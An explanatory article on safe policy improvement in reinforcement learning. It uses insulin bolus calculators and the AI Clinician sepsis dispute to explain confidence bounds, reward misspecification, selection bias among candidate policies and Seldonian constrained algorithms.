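# Safe policy improvement from limited data: learning better control policies under explicit constraints

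## Learning to control from a fixed record of past decisions

Safe policy improvement is a branch of reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. It addresses a situation common in medicine and industry, where people already make decisions by a rule that works tolerably well, have a record of those decisions and their outcomes, and may not experiment with new rules. An algorithm searches the record for a better rule. Before anyone uses the new rule on real patients or machinery, the algorithm must also provide evidence that the rule is no worse than the old one.

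Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a sometimes fatal disease that doctors already treat, but for which past cases might suggest a better treatment. Thomas would call the new treatment safe to adopt only if there is high confidence that it is at least as good as the current one. Safety in this sense is relative to the current treatment, so a new treatment under which many patients die can still count as safe if just as many die under the current one.

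### The bolus calculator

People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood into muscle and liver, so they inject it or wear a pump. Part of it, the basal insulin, regulates glucose between meals. The rest comes in single doses called boluses, which a person takes before eating to counter the rise in glucose that the meal will bring. A bolus calculator, which may be software in the pump or an app on a phone, recommends the size of the dose. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, used a simple one:

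dose = (blood glucose − target) / CF + carbohydrate / CR

Blood glucose and its target are in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the carbohydrate in the meal is in grams, and the dose is in insulin units. CR, the carbohydrate-to-insulin ratio, is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit covers. CF, the correction factor, is the number of mg/dL by which one unit lowers blood glucose. The paper's supplement inverts the unit of CF, giving it as insulin units per mg/dL, but the formula yields a dose only if CF is in mg/dL per unit, as in *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Treatment Adjustment to Exercise in Type 1 Diabetes*. The target in the 2019 paper is 108 mg/dL.

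The settings CR = 10 and CF = 12.5 are close to the best pair for the simulated adult in that paper's main experiment. If the reading is 158 mg/dL, which is 50 above the target, before a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, the correction is 50 / 12.5 = 4 units, the meal needs 60 / 10 = 6 units, and the dose is 10 units. If the reading were 83, which is 25 below the target, the correction would be −2 units and the dose 4 units. Smaller settings give larger doses. With CR = 8.5 and CF = 10, the reading of 158 and the same meal give about 12.1 units, and in the simulator that pair repeatedly makes blood glucose fall too low.

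The right settings differ from person to person. *Simulation-Based Evaluation* gives its "typical" simulated person a CR of 15 and a CF of 20, which results in a dose of 6.5 units for the same reading and meal. Clinicians start with rules of thumb, and the settings are then adjusted with experience. The protocol of the Hypo COMPaSS trial, *Comparison of Optimised MDI versus Pumps with or without Sensors*, uses the "500 rule", which divides 500 by the person's total daily insulin to get CR, so someone on 50 units a day starts at 10. Some calculators are more elaborate than the one above. The formula in *AIDCare*, a proof of concept for software that supports diabetes care, subtracts insulin still active from earlier doses and caps the result, and clinicians lock CR and CF.

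A dose that is too large causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, within hours, because that is how quickly a bolus acts. Thomas and colleagues list symptoms ranging from palpitations, sweating and hunger to confusion, coma and death. Repeated moderate episodes also make it harder for a person to notice the next one, which matters when they are deciding whether to drive. A dose that is somewhat too small leaves the person with hyperglycaemia, or high blood glucose. Most of the harm from hyperglycaemia comes from repeated episodes over years, which lead to the long-term complications of diabetes. Changing CR or CF to guard against one of these errors tends to make the other more likely.

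### States, actions and returns

In reinforcement learning, the state is the situation in which a decision is made. For the calculator, the state is the whole condition of the person's body at that moment, though the formula uses only a glucose reading and an estimate of the meal. The action is the dose. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. It is usually written π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. With its two settings fixed, the calculator is a policy that assigns probability 1 to a single dose in each state, so choosing among such policies means choosing two numbers.

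After each action the state changes, partly by chance. The standard model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. When the policy sees only part of the state, as here, the model is a partially observable Markov decision process. Thomas's 2015 dissertation uses this more general model because people often apply the simpler one to real problems that don't fit it, and an analysis that assumed the simpler model would miss the resulting error.

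An episode is one run of decisions from beginning to end. For the calculator, it is a day with three meals. The reward is a number that scores what happens at each step. Thomas and colleagues took theirs from earlier work on insulin dosing. A minute with blood glucose at 108 mg/dL scores zero, and any other minute gets a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from 108. The penalty is twice as large below 108 as it is the same distance above, so one minute at 88 gets the same penalty as two minutes at 128.

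The return is the total reward over one episode. In the insulin case it is an average over the day's 1,441 minute-by-minute readings, and a perfect day has a return of zero. In other problems the return is often a discounted sum, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

Expected return is the average return a policy would earn over all the episodes it could encounter. Most reinforcement learning algorithms look for the policy with the highest expected return, but nobody can observe it directly. The same settings can produce a good day and then a bad one, depending on when and how much the person eats. To map expected return for one simulated adult, Thomas and colleagues ran 500 simulated days for every pair of settings on a grid. They could learn little from a single day because daily returns varied widely compared with the gap in expected return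 between a dangerous pair and a good one.

### What the record contains

Many reinforcement learning programs learn by trial and error. A program can lose many board games without harm, but trying out insulin doses on a person with diabetes could injure them. The learner therefore works from logged data, a fixed record of past episodes. Each entry holds the readings, doses and rewards of one episode, together with the policy that produced them, known as the behaviour policy. If the record shows that 10 units led to a poor result, the learner can't go back and try 8.

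A single patient's record is small because each day supplies only one episode, or 365 a year. Counting each meal as an episode would triple the number, but the statistical methods treat episodes as independent, and the breakfast dose affects the reading before lunch. Advertising, where some of these methods were first tested, provides far more data. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) used data from a company website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, and one of its illustrations uses 100,000 episodes, which a single patient would take about 274 years to produce.

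Pooling the records of many patients gives more data for estimating whether a change helps on average, but a change that does may still harm a patient whose body responds unusually. The guarantee sought in the 2019 paper was for the individual patient.

Even a large record can lack the data needed to evaluate a different policy. Suppose the person has used CR = 10 and CF = 12.5 every day for a year. Whenever the reading was 158 and the meal was 60 grams, the dose was 10 units, so the record has no instance of 12 units in that situation. On other days the person did take 12 units, but before larger meals or at higher readings. Applying those results to this situation requires a model of how the body handles insulin, and the conclusion is only as good as the model. Thomas and colleagues therefore state that their algorithm cannot evaluate any other policy if one pair of settings is always used.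 *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* makes the same point more generally, noting that there are no data on what an action would do in a state where the behaviour policy never takes it.

Somebody must therefore have varied the settings before any learning can begin. In the insulin experiment, each simulated day used a new pair of settings, drawn at random from ranges that a physician might plausibly allow (8.5 to 11 for CR, 10 to 15 for CF). This is hard to reconcile with the premise that nobody may experiment, since even these modest ranges contained settings that were dangerous for the simulated patient. Routine care also produces some variation, but it is less useful. In *Mobile App for Assisting Patients With Type 1 Diabetes*, people with poor long-term control kept a logbook of intensive readings for three days, and an endocrinologist then adjusted their doses where necessary. Such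 changes are few and respond to problems, so the days before and after a change may differ in more than the dose.

The learner must also assume that the future will resemble the past. Thomas gives the medical example of a bacterium that has become resistant to a drug since the hospital collected its data. An algorithm using the old cases will overestimate the drug's effectiveness.

### Confidence bounds

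A short and noisy record can make a poor policy look good by luck. The methods guard against this with one-sided confidence bounds. In an invented example, a person uses one pair of settings for 30 days, and the 30 returns average −0.12, with a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 0.06. Another 30 days would have given a somewhat different average, so the true expected return may well be worse than −0.12. A 95 per cent lower confidence bound is a number calculated from the record in a way that puts it above the true expected return for at most 5 per cent of the records that chance might have produced.

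One common recipe, based on Student's t-test, subtracts a margin from the average:

lower bound = average − t × (standard deviation / √number of episodes)

The factor t comes from a table and is about 1.70 for 30 episodes at 95 per cent confidence. The margin is then 0.019 and the bound −0.139. If the patient supplied 120 days of data with the same average and spread, the margin would shrink to 0.009. Four times the data roughly halves the margin, so a patient who supplies one episode a day can wait a long time for a firm answer.

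The 5 per cent is the δ (delta) of this field, the risk of error that the user agrees to accept. It describes how often the recipe would fail over many possible records, not the probability that a particular bound is wrong. The bound is one-sided because the only mistake that matters here is overestimating the policy. Allowing for error in one direction only also gives a smaller margin (a two-sided interval would need a factor of 2.05). For a harm, such as time spent with low blood glucose, the useful bound is the upper one. The t-test recipe treats the average as normally distributed, which is only roughly true. Other recipes avoid that assumption but need more data.

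All this applies to a policy that the person has already used. If a policy is untried, its returns must first be estimated from episodes produced by a different policy, which is called off-policy evaluation. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* used 100,000 episodes from a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill, with returns scaled between 0 and 1. The estimate for the untried policy was 0.191, with a 95 per cent lower bound of 0.154. If the policy in use had an expected return of 0.16, the estimate would favour switching, but the lower bound would not yet justify it.

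### Where the methods came from

Kakade and Langford had already studied guaranteed improvement in 2002. Their method, conservative policy iteration, improves a policy in steps that theory shows to be safe, although they did not mean it as a practical safeguard. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) tested the method on a toy problem in which an agent crosses a small grid. The method needed more episodes than the paper's graphs could show before it first changed the policy.

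Their own algorithm takes two numbers from the user, a floor for expected return and a probability δ. It outputs a policy whose expected return falls below the floor with probability at most δ. If no candidate has enough evidence behind it, the algorithm outputs No Solution Found, and the current policy stays in place. Ghavamzadeh and Theocharous worked at Adobe, and the realistic test case was choosing advertisements for website visitors.

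The wider framework was developed over the next four years. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) described an early version, and *Science* published the final paper in November 2019, three years after the first submission. The framework covers prediction and classification as well as control, and algorithms that meet its probabilistic constraints are called Seldonian.

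The name comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Asimov's robots obey three laws that allow no exceptions, the first of which forbids them to harm a human being. Thomas and colleagues observe that in the fiction these laws fail to control the robots adequately because they don't allow for probability, and that Seldon works on a problem that would probably have required probabilistic constraints. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a website that presents the work to general readers, explains that such constraints are needed in practice because an algorithm that had to be certain of never causing harm could never act.

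The 2015 algorithms are a special case of the 2019 framework in which the only undesirable behaviour the user can rule out is a fall in expected return. The full framework also lets the user name another harm, such as more frequent low blood glucose, and limit its risk directly.

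## How maximising expected return can harm patients

An algorithm that maximises expected return can harm a patient in two ways. First, the return may let gains in one area offset harm in another, so the patient can end up worse off even though the algorithm did what its users asked. Second, even if the return is well defined, there may be too little data to show which policy has the highest expected return, and the algorithm may pick one that did well in the data only by chance. Collecting more data helps with the second problem but not the first.

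### A return that trades highs for lows

In the insulin example, Thomas and colleagues gave a minute with blood glucose g this reward:

−(g − 108)² / 1623 if g is below 108 mg/dL

−(g − 108)² / 3246 if g is 108 mg/dL or more

Clinicians would usually like to keep glucose from running high without ever letting it run low. But no treatment completely rules out lows, so a single return has to assign relative weights to high and low glucose.

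Surprisingly, this reward function penalises a minute at 54 mg/dL less than a minute at 200, although 54 is well under the 70 that the paper counts as hypoglycaemic. The penalty is 54²/1623, or about 1.80, at 54 and 92²/3246, or about 2.61, at 200. If larger insulin doses turn an hour at 200 into an hour at 54, the day's return, an average over 1,441 readings, improves by 60 × (2.61 − 1.80)/1441, or about 0.034. That is a big improvement, given that the starting policy in the main experiment had an expected return of −0.1116.

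The penalty is the squared distance from 108, doubled for lows, but glucose can rise much further above 108 than it can fall below it. A low receives the same penalty as a high 1.41 times as far from 108, so an hour at 54 is equivalent to an hour at 184, and an hour at 40 to an hour at 204. An hour at 40 therefore gives a better return than an hour at 210. Few clinicians would prefer the hour at 40, because a deep low is the more immediate danger.

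Maximising this return does not necessarily produce more lows. Thomas and colleagues checked all 27 candidate policies for the simulated adult in the main experiment, and every policy that raised the expected return also increased the time spent high. This change was in the safer direction because the starting settings already caused lows that smaller doses could prevent. For another patient whose starting doses are too small, maximising the return could instead reduce highs and cause more lows, and the user can't tell in advance which will happen.

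### Why a larger penalty is hard to set

The obvious fix is to penalise lows more heavily, but a penalty large enough to make an hour at 54 count as worse than an hour at 300 leads to a policy that gives too little insulin. Lows must count at least 2.9 times as much as highs at the same distance from the target for an hour at 54 to be penalised more than an hour at 200, and about 13 times as much for it to be penalised more than an hour at 300. With a factor of 13, an hour at a harmless 90 is penalised as much as an hour at 173, so the policy with the highest expected return keeps glucose too high.

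In general, a penalty changes the objective to

expected return − λ × expected harm

where λ (lambda) is a weight that the user picks. If λ is too small, the algorithm ignores the harm, and if it is too large, the algorithm ignores everything else. The right value depends on how much return and how much harm each policy would produce, which is what the user was hoping to learn from the data.

Thomas and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a much simpler problem, predicting job applicants' aptitude from their résumé scores. Ordinary linear regression, trained on 1,000 invented applicants, favoured one of two groups. The average prediction error differed between the groups by 0.67, on a scale where aptitude mostly lies between −3 and 3. To bring the gap below 0.1 on average, λ had to be about 4.9. They found this value by drawing 1,000 new training sets and repeating the regression at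 many values of λ. Someone with only one set of data can't do this, and the value wouldn't carry over to a problem with different units.

Some algorithms avoid a single weight by computing the Pareto frontier, the set of policies for which any improvement on one measure worsens another. The user still has to pick a policy from the set. Methods with a cost budget treat the weight as a Lagrange multiplier and adjust it automatically, but they rely on an estimate of the cost.

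### Picking the luckiest estimate

Suppose a clinic compares 27 candidate policies, as in the insulin experiment, and all of them are exactly as good as the current one. The clinic estimates each policy's gain with a standard error of 0.1, so an estimate is typically wrong by about that much. It then picks the policy with the highest estimate, so the estimates that come out too low have no effect on the result. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate is on average about two standard errors above the truth, and the chosen policy appears to offer a gain of about 0.2 when its true gain is zero.

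Testing each candidate separately at the 5 per cent level would not prevent this. If the candidates' errors were independent, the chance that at least one of the 27 passes would be 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75 per cent. Candidates judged from the same days of data share some of their errors, which makes the effect smaller but rarely removes it.

If the policies were equal, the mistake would do no harm. It becomes dangerous when some are worse than the current policy, and most dangerous when the bad ones are also the least tried, because an algorithm that picks the highest estimate favours the policies with the least data. A policy that is worse than the current one by 0.2 must be overestimated by 0.4 to show a gain of 0.2. If its standard error is 0.1, that is an error of four standard errors, which happens about 3 times in 100,000. If there is little data on the policy and its standard error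 is 0.4, an error of one standard error is enough, and that happens 16 per cent of the time.

A heavier penalty on harm can't fix this, because the algorithm has to estimate the harm from the same record. If a policy causes a severe low on 2 per cent of days, there is a 55 per cent chance that thirty days of data will contain none. The estimated harm is then zero, and so is the penalty, however large λ is. With five such policies and thirty days of data on each, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one will show no severe lows. A very large λ would steer the algorithm towards that policy.

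In Thomas and colleagues' regression experiments, methods with a large penalty still produced unfair predictions when there was little data. A penalty also failed to prevent harm in the insulin simulation. The return already counted lows double, yet the standard algorithm, which returned whichever of the 27 candidates had the highest estimate, often chose one that caused more lows. In the worst of those cases, the expected return also fell, even though the algorithm was meant to maximise it. Thomas and colleagues conclude that punishing lows more heavily "is not a solution", because the algorithm does not reliably increase the return.

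### The AI Clinician

The best-known medical dispute about such policies concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Treatment in intensive care includes intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Clinicians disagree about how much of each to give. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to hospital records to look for better doses. They called the result the AI Clinician.

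*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), a later study that showed the system's advice to clinicians, summarises the training. The developers divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 groups, called states, with similar vital signs, laboratory results and other measurements. Five levels of fluid combined with five levels of vasopressor made 25 actions. For every state and action, the developers counted which states patients moved to next and turned the counts into a table of probabilities. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards. A standard procedure called policy iteration then used the table to find the action with the highest expected return in each state.

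The developers trained 500 versions and kept the one with the best lower confidence bound on held-out patients. The best of 500 bounds is partly due to luck, so it was important that they then tested the chosen version on a second database. They estimated that its treatments were on average better than the clinicians', and they found the lowest mortality among patients whose actual doses had been close to the advised ones. The mortality finding is weak evidence on its own, since clinicians may depart from the usual doses because a patient is already doing badly.

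There is little data for each combination of state and action. The developers used 17,083 patients with about 14 blocks each, or roughly 246,000 blocks in total. With 750 × 25 = 18,750 combinations, that is about 13 blocks per combination on average. Many combinations have far fewer because clinicians give the same few treatments most of the time.

### Rare treatments in very sick patients

Critics argued that this leads to dangerous advice for the sickest patients. *How Consistent Are Clinicians?* (Park, Sivaraman and Perer, 2024) summarises the argument and attributes it to Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The usual treatments have consistently poor results in these patients, with enough cases to make the estimates reliable. But a rarely used treatment may have a high estimated value only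 because the few patients who received it happened to survive.

A simplified example shows how easily this happens. Suppose that 40 per cent of the patients in some state survive, whatever the treatment. The true value of every treatment is then 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20. With 200 cases, the estimate for the usual treatment will usually be within about 7 points of that. If a rare treatment has six cases, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least four patients survive, which gives it an estimated value of +33 or more. With ten such treatments, the chance that at least one looks this good is 86 per cent.

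In a state where 95 per cent of patients survive, the usual treatment has a value of 90. The maximum is 100, so a rare treatment can appear at most 10 points better by chance. This margin is larger in states where fewer patients survive, so chance overestimates do the most damage where survival is least likely.

The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They had limited the system to treatments that clinicians gave relatively often, and had removed rare or unseen transitions from the options. In 513 of the 750 states, clinicians had chosen the treatment the system advised more than 5 per cent of the time.

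This gives limited protection. A state has about 330 blocks on average, so 5 per cent is some 16 cases. With 40 per cent survival, 16 cases leave a standard error of about 24 points. In the other 237 states, clinicians had chosen the advised treatment even less often. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, repeated the work with the developers' published code and found 15 states where clinicians had given the advised treatment at most 1 per cent of the time. One of these states occurred 632 times in the training data. Its patients had mostly normal readings, and the most common treatment, given 161 times, was 30 millilitres of fluid and no vasopressor. The learned policy called for 848 millilitres and a substantial dose of vasopressor, a treatment clinicians had given six times.

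Jeter and colleagues raised other objections, with mixed success. They trained a similar system and pointed to a patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while the system advised no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues fairly replied that this was a different model, trained on 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs, and that one hand-picked patient proves nothing about the original.

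A stronger objection was that in most of the 500 versions, a policy of giving no drugs at all scored better than the clinicians. Komorowski and colleagues explained that the scoring method evaluates the no-drug policy using only patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They denied that the same bias affected their own policy, which on average gave more vasopressor than the clinicians. This explanation accounts for the result, but it also confirms that the score depends heavily on which patients remain in the comparison.

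### A dispute about the reward

The two groups also disagreed about the objective. Jeter and colleagues objected that a reward based only on survival does not teach the system how fluids and vasopressors affect blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues answered that survival is what matters to patients, and that trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets. They also argued that clinicians often do harm by giving too much fluid to improve patients' readings. Both positions are reasonable, and the disagreement is hard to settle with retrospective data.

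The choice of reward has large effects on the advice, though. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, trained one policy with a reward only at the end of the stay and another that also earned reward whenever a patient's predicted risk of death fell. The added reward lowered the average amount of fluid advised over four hours from 485 to 419 millilitres. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare*, which tests a different learning method on septic patients, reports that policies also changed significantly with the length of the time step, the choice of measurements and even the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts the training. Changing the seed changes neither the patients nor the objective, so advice that depends on the seed isn't based on the evidence alone.

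### What clinicians found in the advice

Several groups have since had clinicians examine the advice. Ji and colleagues compared the learned policy with patients' full medical notes. One patient was recovering well after heart bypass surgery, and her doctors were gently removing excess fluid. The policy would have restarted both fluids and vasopressors at higher doses, risking fluid in her lungs. The model also predicted that patients would leave intensive care within four hours of receiving vasopressors, which makes no clinical sense because staff first wean patients off these drugs and watch them. The model's table of probabilities evidently reflected how the hospital recorded its data as well as the effects of treatment.

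Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), a group that included several of the AI Clinician's developers, reached a more favourable result in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They defined four plainly hazardous choices, such as leaving very low blood pressure untreated or giving the maximum dose of vasopressor to someone whose blood pressure is already high. The AI Clinician made three of these choices less often than the clinicians had, and the difference for the fourth was not significant. Some of the clinicians' choices may have been deliberate, for instance in dying patients, so the comparison probably overstates the system's advantage.

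Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous choice, a figure they reached "by trial and error". Of 984,269 decisions, the clinicians had made 21,489 hazardous ones, the original system 20,079 and the retrained system 18,929. The penalty therefore reduced the system's hazardous choices by only about 6 per cent.

The harm such advice would do depends on how clinicians use it. The 24 intensive-care clinicians in the 2023 study by Sivaraman and colleagues seldom treated it as an order. Some ignored it throughout, and some relied on part of it in every case. Others accepted or rejected each recommendation whole, or took one part, such as the advice on fluids, and changed the rest.

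The most recent check concerns a different sepsis system, which bases its choices unusually directly on estimates. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that finds the 100 most similar past cases, groups them by which of 12 treatments the patients received, and recommends the treatment with the lowest mortality. If the cases were spread evenly, each group would contain about eight.

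On 6,928 patients held out from training, the model's advice scored an estimated 2.97 higher than the clinicians' decisions, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.22 to 4.61. The estimated difference was −1.43 for patients whose plausible treatments varied widely and −2.98 for those with abnormal readings in many organ systems. Neither figure is clearly below zero, but both are significantly worse than those for the remaining patients. The advice did about as well for the most severely ill patients as for others, which does not fit the critics' prediction that the sickest would fare worst, at least for this model.

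The researchers also gave six complex cases to 228 critical care physicians and had a panel of five experts rate every possible treatment. Without advice, the physicians chose a top-rated treatment 47.1 per cent of the time. Always following the recommendation would have resulted in a top-rated treatment 31.8 per cent of the time. Physicians who saw the recommendation and could depart from it chose one 56.3 per cent of the time, although the improvement over unaided physicians was not statistically significant. When the advice was poor, they often chose a treatment close to the advised one. The good average score on old records therefore did not reveal the weak recommendations in cases where a doctor would most want help, though the physicians' judgement made up for much of this weakness.

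### What better data and other objectives can do

The policy with the highest expected return would be the right one to use if the return expressed what the patient and clinician want and the estimates were accurate. Estimates improve with more data. In the example of 27 policies, a hundred times as much data would cut the standard error from 0.1 to 0.01, and the imaginary gain from 0.2 to 0.02. In the insulin simulation, the standard algorithm rarely made harmful choices after a few months of data. But it is hard for a user to know when they have enough data. Thomas and colleagues could tell because they could test every policy the algorithm returned in a simulator.

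More data would not correct a wrong objective. In the job applicant example, Thomas and colleagues worked out what linear regression would do with unlimited data, and the gap between the groups was still 0.67.

Even a very large record of sepsis treatment may be of limited use. Park and colleagues trained models on more than two million hourly records from 33,779 patients to predict how the severity of the illness would change. Giving the models the real doses hardly improved the predictions, and shuffling the doses between patients hardly made them worse. One possible reason is that clinicians in these hospitals treat similar patients so similarly that the differences in treatment have little measurable effect. If so, the differences in value between treatments are small compared with the noise in the estimates, and noise will mostly determine which treatment an algorithm picks when it chooses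 the highest estimate.

Estimates from a large record can also be biased. Sicker patients receive more treatment and die more often, so treatment looks harmful if the states do not adequately separate them from healthier patients. Liu and colleagues found that learned policies were biased against aggressive treatment for this reason, and reduced the bias by grouping patients in a way that accounted for treatment and outcome.

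They also changed the system to show clinicians every treatment whose estimated value is not significantly below the best, and to mark treatments that never occurred in the data. This reflects uncertainty due to chance better than a single recommendation does, but it does not measure bias. The system rejected 69.9 per cent of the clinicians' actual decisions with 99 per cent confidence. That figure is hard to trust because the patients' records may omit some of the clinicians' reasons.

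Another option is to use a robust method, which looks for a policy that does reasonably well in every environment in a set, instead of maximising the average return. The set might include an environment for each plausible way a patient's body could respond to insulin. This protects a patient who differs from the average, provided the set includes someone like them. Thomas and colleagues point out that most such methods perform poorly unless the user can supply a small set that very probably contains the real environment.

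Risk-sensitive methods instead penalise highly variable returns, or maximise the average return over the worst episodes, called the conditional value at risk. Suppose one insulin policy has an average return of −0.10 but averages −0.90 on its worst 5 per cent of days, while another averages −0.12 overall and −0.30 on its worst 5 per cent. Maximising expected return favours the first policy, but many patients would probably prefer the second, which has the higher conditional value at risk.

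But a day can have a bad return because glucose ran low or because it ran high, and the measure does not distinguish between them. With the glucose return above, a policy could improve its worst days by replacing long highs with deep lows. The estimates are also noisier, because the worst 5 per cent of 100 days is only five days.

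## Writing the constraint separately from the objective

Penalties, robust methods and risk-sensitive objectives all fold the harm into the quantity that the algorithm maximises. The alternative is to leave the return as it is and state the limit on harm as a separate condition. Thomas and colleagues do this in what they call a Seldonian optimisation problem:

maximise f(a) over algorithms a in A

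subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for each constraint i

Here D is the whole record, such as 120 days of one patient's readings and doses. It is random because chance partly determined what the patient ate and how the body responded. A learning algorithm a turns a record into a policy, a(D), and A is the set of algorithms the designer considers. The function f scores algorithms, for instance by the expected return of the policies they produce. Each gᵢ takes a policy and gives a number that is positive if the policy does what the user wants to rule out. For each constraint, the user accepts a risk of failure δᵢ.

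The user chooses g and δ, and the designer has to build an algorithm that satisfies the constraint for any g in some announced class. Setting a limit is easier than setting the penalty weight λ because the limit has units the user understands. In the job applicant example, g is the gap between the groups' average prediction errors minus a tolerance ε, so a user who can accept a gap of 0.1 sets ε to 0.1. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, make a similar complaint about methods that limit how far a new policy may depart from the old one. Users want to control a risk, but they have to set a penalty weight or a permitted distance and find out by trial and error what risk results.

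Each constraint holds with its own probability. If a user sets δ = 0.05 for both lows and highs, at least one of the two constraints may fail for up to 10 per cent of records. Thomas and colleagues suggest in their 2017 preprint that a user who needs both to hold can merge them into a single g that equals 0 when both hold and 1 otherwise.

### Why the constraint applies to the algorithm

A fixed policy either increases a patient's lows or it doesn't, whatever data anyone has collected, so the probability that it is safe is either 0 or 1. Requiring a policy to be safe with probability 0.95 therefore amounts to telling the user to choose a safe policy, which the user doesn't know how to do.

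Another option is to test each policy separately and consider only those that the data support as safe with 95 per cent confidence. This fails, as it does for the clinic's 27 candidates, because some unsafe policies may pass by luck. Thomas and colleagues point out that the probability of choosing an unsafe policy can be as high as δ times the number of policies, or 1 if that product exceeds 1. In the Seldonian constraint, the probability applies to a(D), the policy chosen at the end of the search, so the designer has to allow for the luck involved in selection.

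The constraint also differs from a chance constraint, an older tool of operations research that limits the probability of a bad event when a given policy is in use. That probability is a property of the policy, and computing it usually requires knowing the distribution of future situations. The two kinds of constraint can be combined. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a tumour classifier for which g is at most zero only if the classifier misses a malignant tumour with probability at most 0.1 per cent. Here 0.1 per cent is the tolerated error rate in use, and δ is the risk that the algorithm returns a classifier with a higher rate. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical certificate for AI regulation, instead uses δ for the tolerated failure rate and α for the risk that the certificate is wrong.

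### Defining harm by recognising it

For control problems, Thomas and colleagues use

g(θ) = E[r′(H) | θ₀] − E[r′(H) | θ]

where θ₀ is the current policy, θ is the new one, and H is the history of one episode, here a day. The user supplies r′, a second return that scores only the harm. In the simplest version, r′ is −1 if the bad outcome occurred that day and 0 if it did not. Then g is the increase in the frequency of bad days. If the current policy leads to a low on 10 per cent of days and the new one on 12 per cent, g = −0.10 + 0.12 = 0.02, which violates the constraint. At 7 per cent, g would be −0.03.

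To define r′, the user only has to recognise a bad outcome. UMass Amherst gives the example of a medical researcher who looks at blood glucose traces and marks those that fall below the hypoglycaemia threshold. The researcher doesn't need to know which calculator settings cause the lows, because the algorithm has to work that out from the marked traces.

A yes-or-no label treats a brief dip in blood sugar the same as a coma. In their main insulin experiment, Thomas and colleagues instead used only the half of the reward function that applies below 108 mg/dL, so an hour at 40 counts 2.5 times as much as an hour at 65. They leave the choice to clinicians, who would have to decide, for example, whether, and by how much, mild lows may increase if highs become much rarer.

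*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same form to language models, with g based on the expected harmfulness of a model's responses.

### What δ = 0.05 promises

If the same patient could live through the same 120 days many times, with different meals and different luck, and the algorithm ran once on each record, setting δ = 0.05 would guarantee only that at most about 5 per cent of those runs returned a policy for which g is above zero.

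In particular, it does not mean that at most 5 per cent of patients come to harm. Suppose a hospital learns one policy from a pooled record and uses it for 10,000 patients. If that pooled record is one of the unlucky 5 per cent, all 10,000 may receive a policy that is worse on average. If the hospital instead runs the algorithm on each patient's own record, up to 500 patients, on average, may receive a policy that increases their own lows. How much harm they suffer depends on the size of the increase, which δ does not limit.

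The guarantee also does not mean that a returned policy has a 95 per cent probability of being safe. No Solution Found (NSF) counts as satisfying the constraint because it leaves the current policy in place. Suppose that every candidate is harmful and that the algorithm, run for 1,000 patients, returns NSF for 960 and a new policy for 40. All 40 new policies are harmful, but the guarantee still holds because the algorithm has failed for only 4 per cent of the records.

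The guarantee also covers only one run. Thomas and colleagues note that the risk of returning a harmful policy at least once in k runs can reach kδ. A clinic that reruns the algorithm every month with δ = 0.05 accepts a risk of up to 60 per cent over a year. It could set δ to 0.05/12, or about 0.004, for each run, but it would then need more data before any policy passed.

### Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms

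Finding the best algorithm in A is usually intractable, so Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm Seldonian if it satisfies the constraints and merely tries to make f large. Proving that it satisfies them typically requires a bound that holds for any distribution of outcomes, such as Hoeffding's inequality. For m independent episodes whose returns lie within a range of width b, Hoeffding's margin is

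b × √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

In the earlier example of 30 days with a standard deviation of 0.06, the t-test gave a margin of 0.019. If the returns could lie anywhere between −1 and 0, Hoeffding's margin would be 0.22. Reducing it to 0.019 would take about 4,150 days of data, or more than 11 years. According to *Bounding the Black Box*, such conservative bounds can force developers to abandon models that are safe enough.

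A quasi-Seldonian algorithm uses an approximate method such as the t-test, so its risk of failure is only roughly δ. Thomas and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because high-risk medical research relies on the same tests. They want designers to state the false assumptions openly, and they reject calling a t-test algorithm Seldonian "provided that averages are normally distributed", because averages in real problems are only approximately normal.

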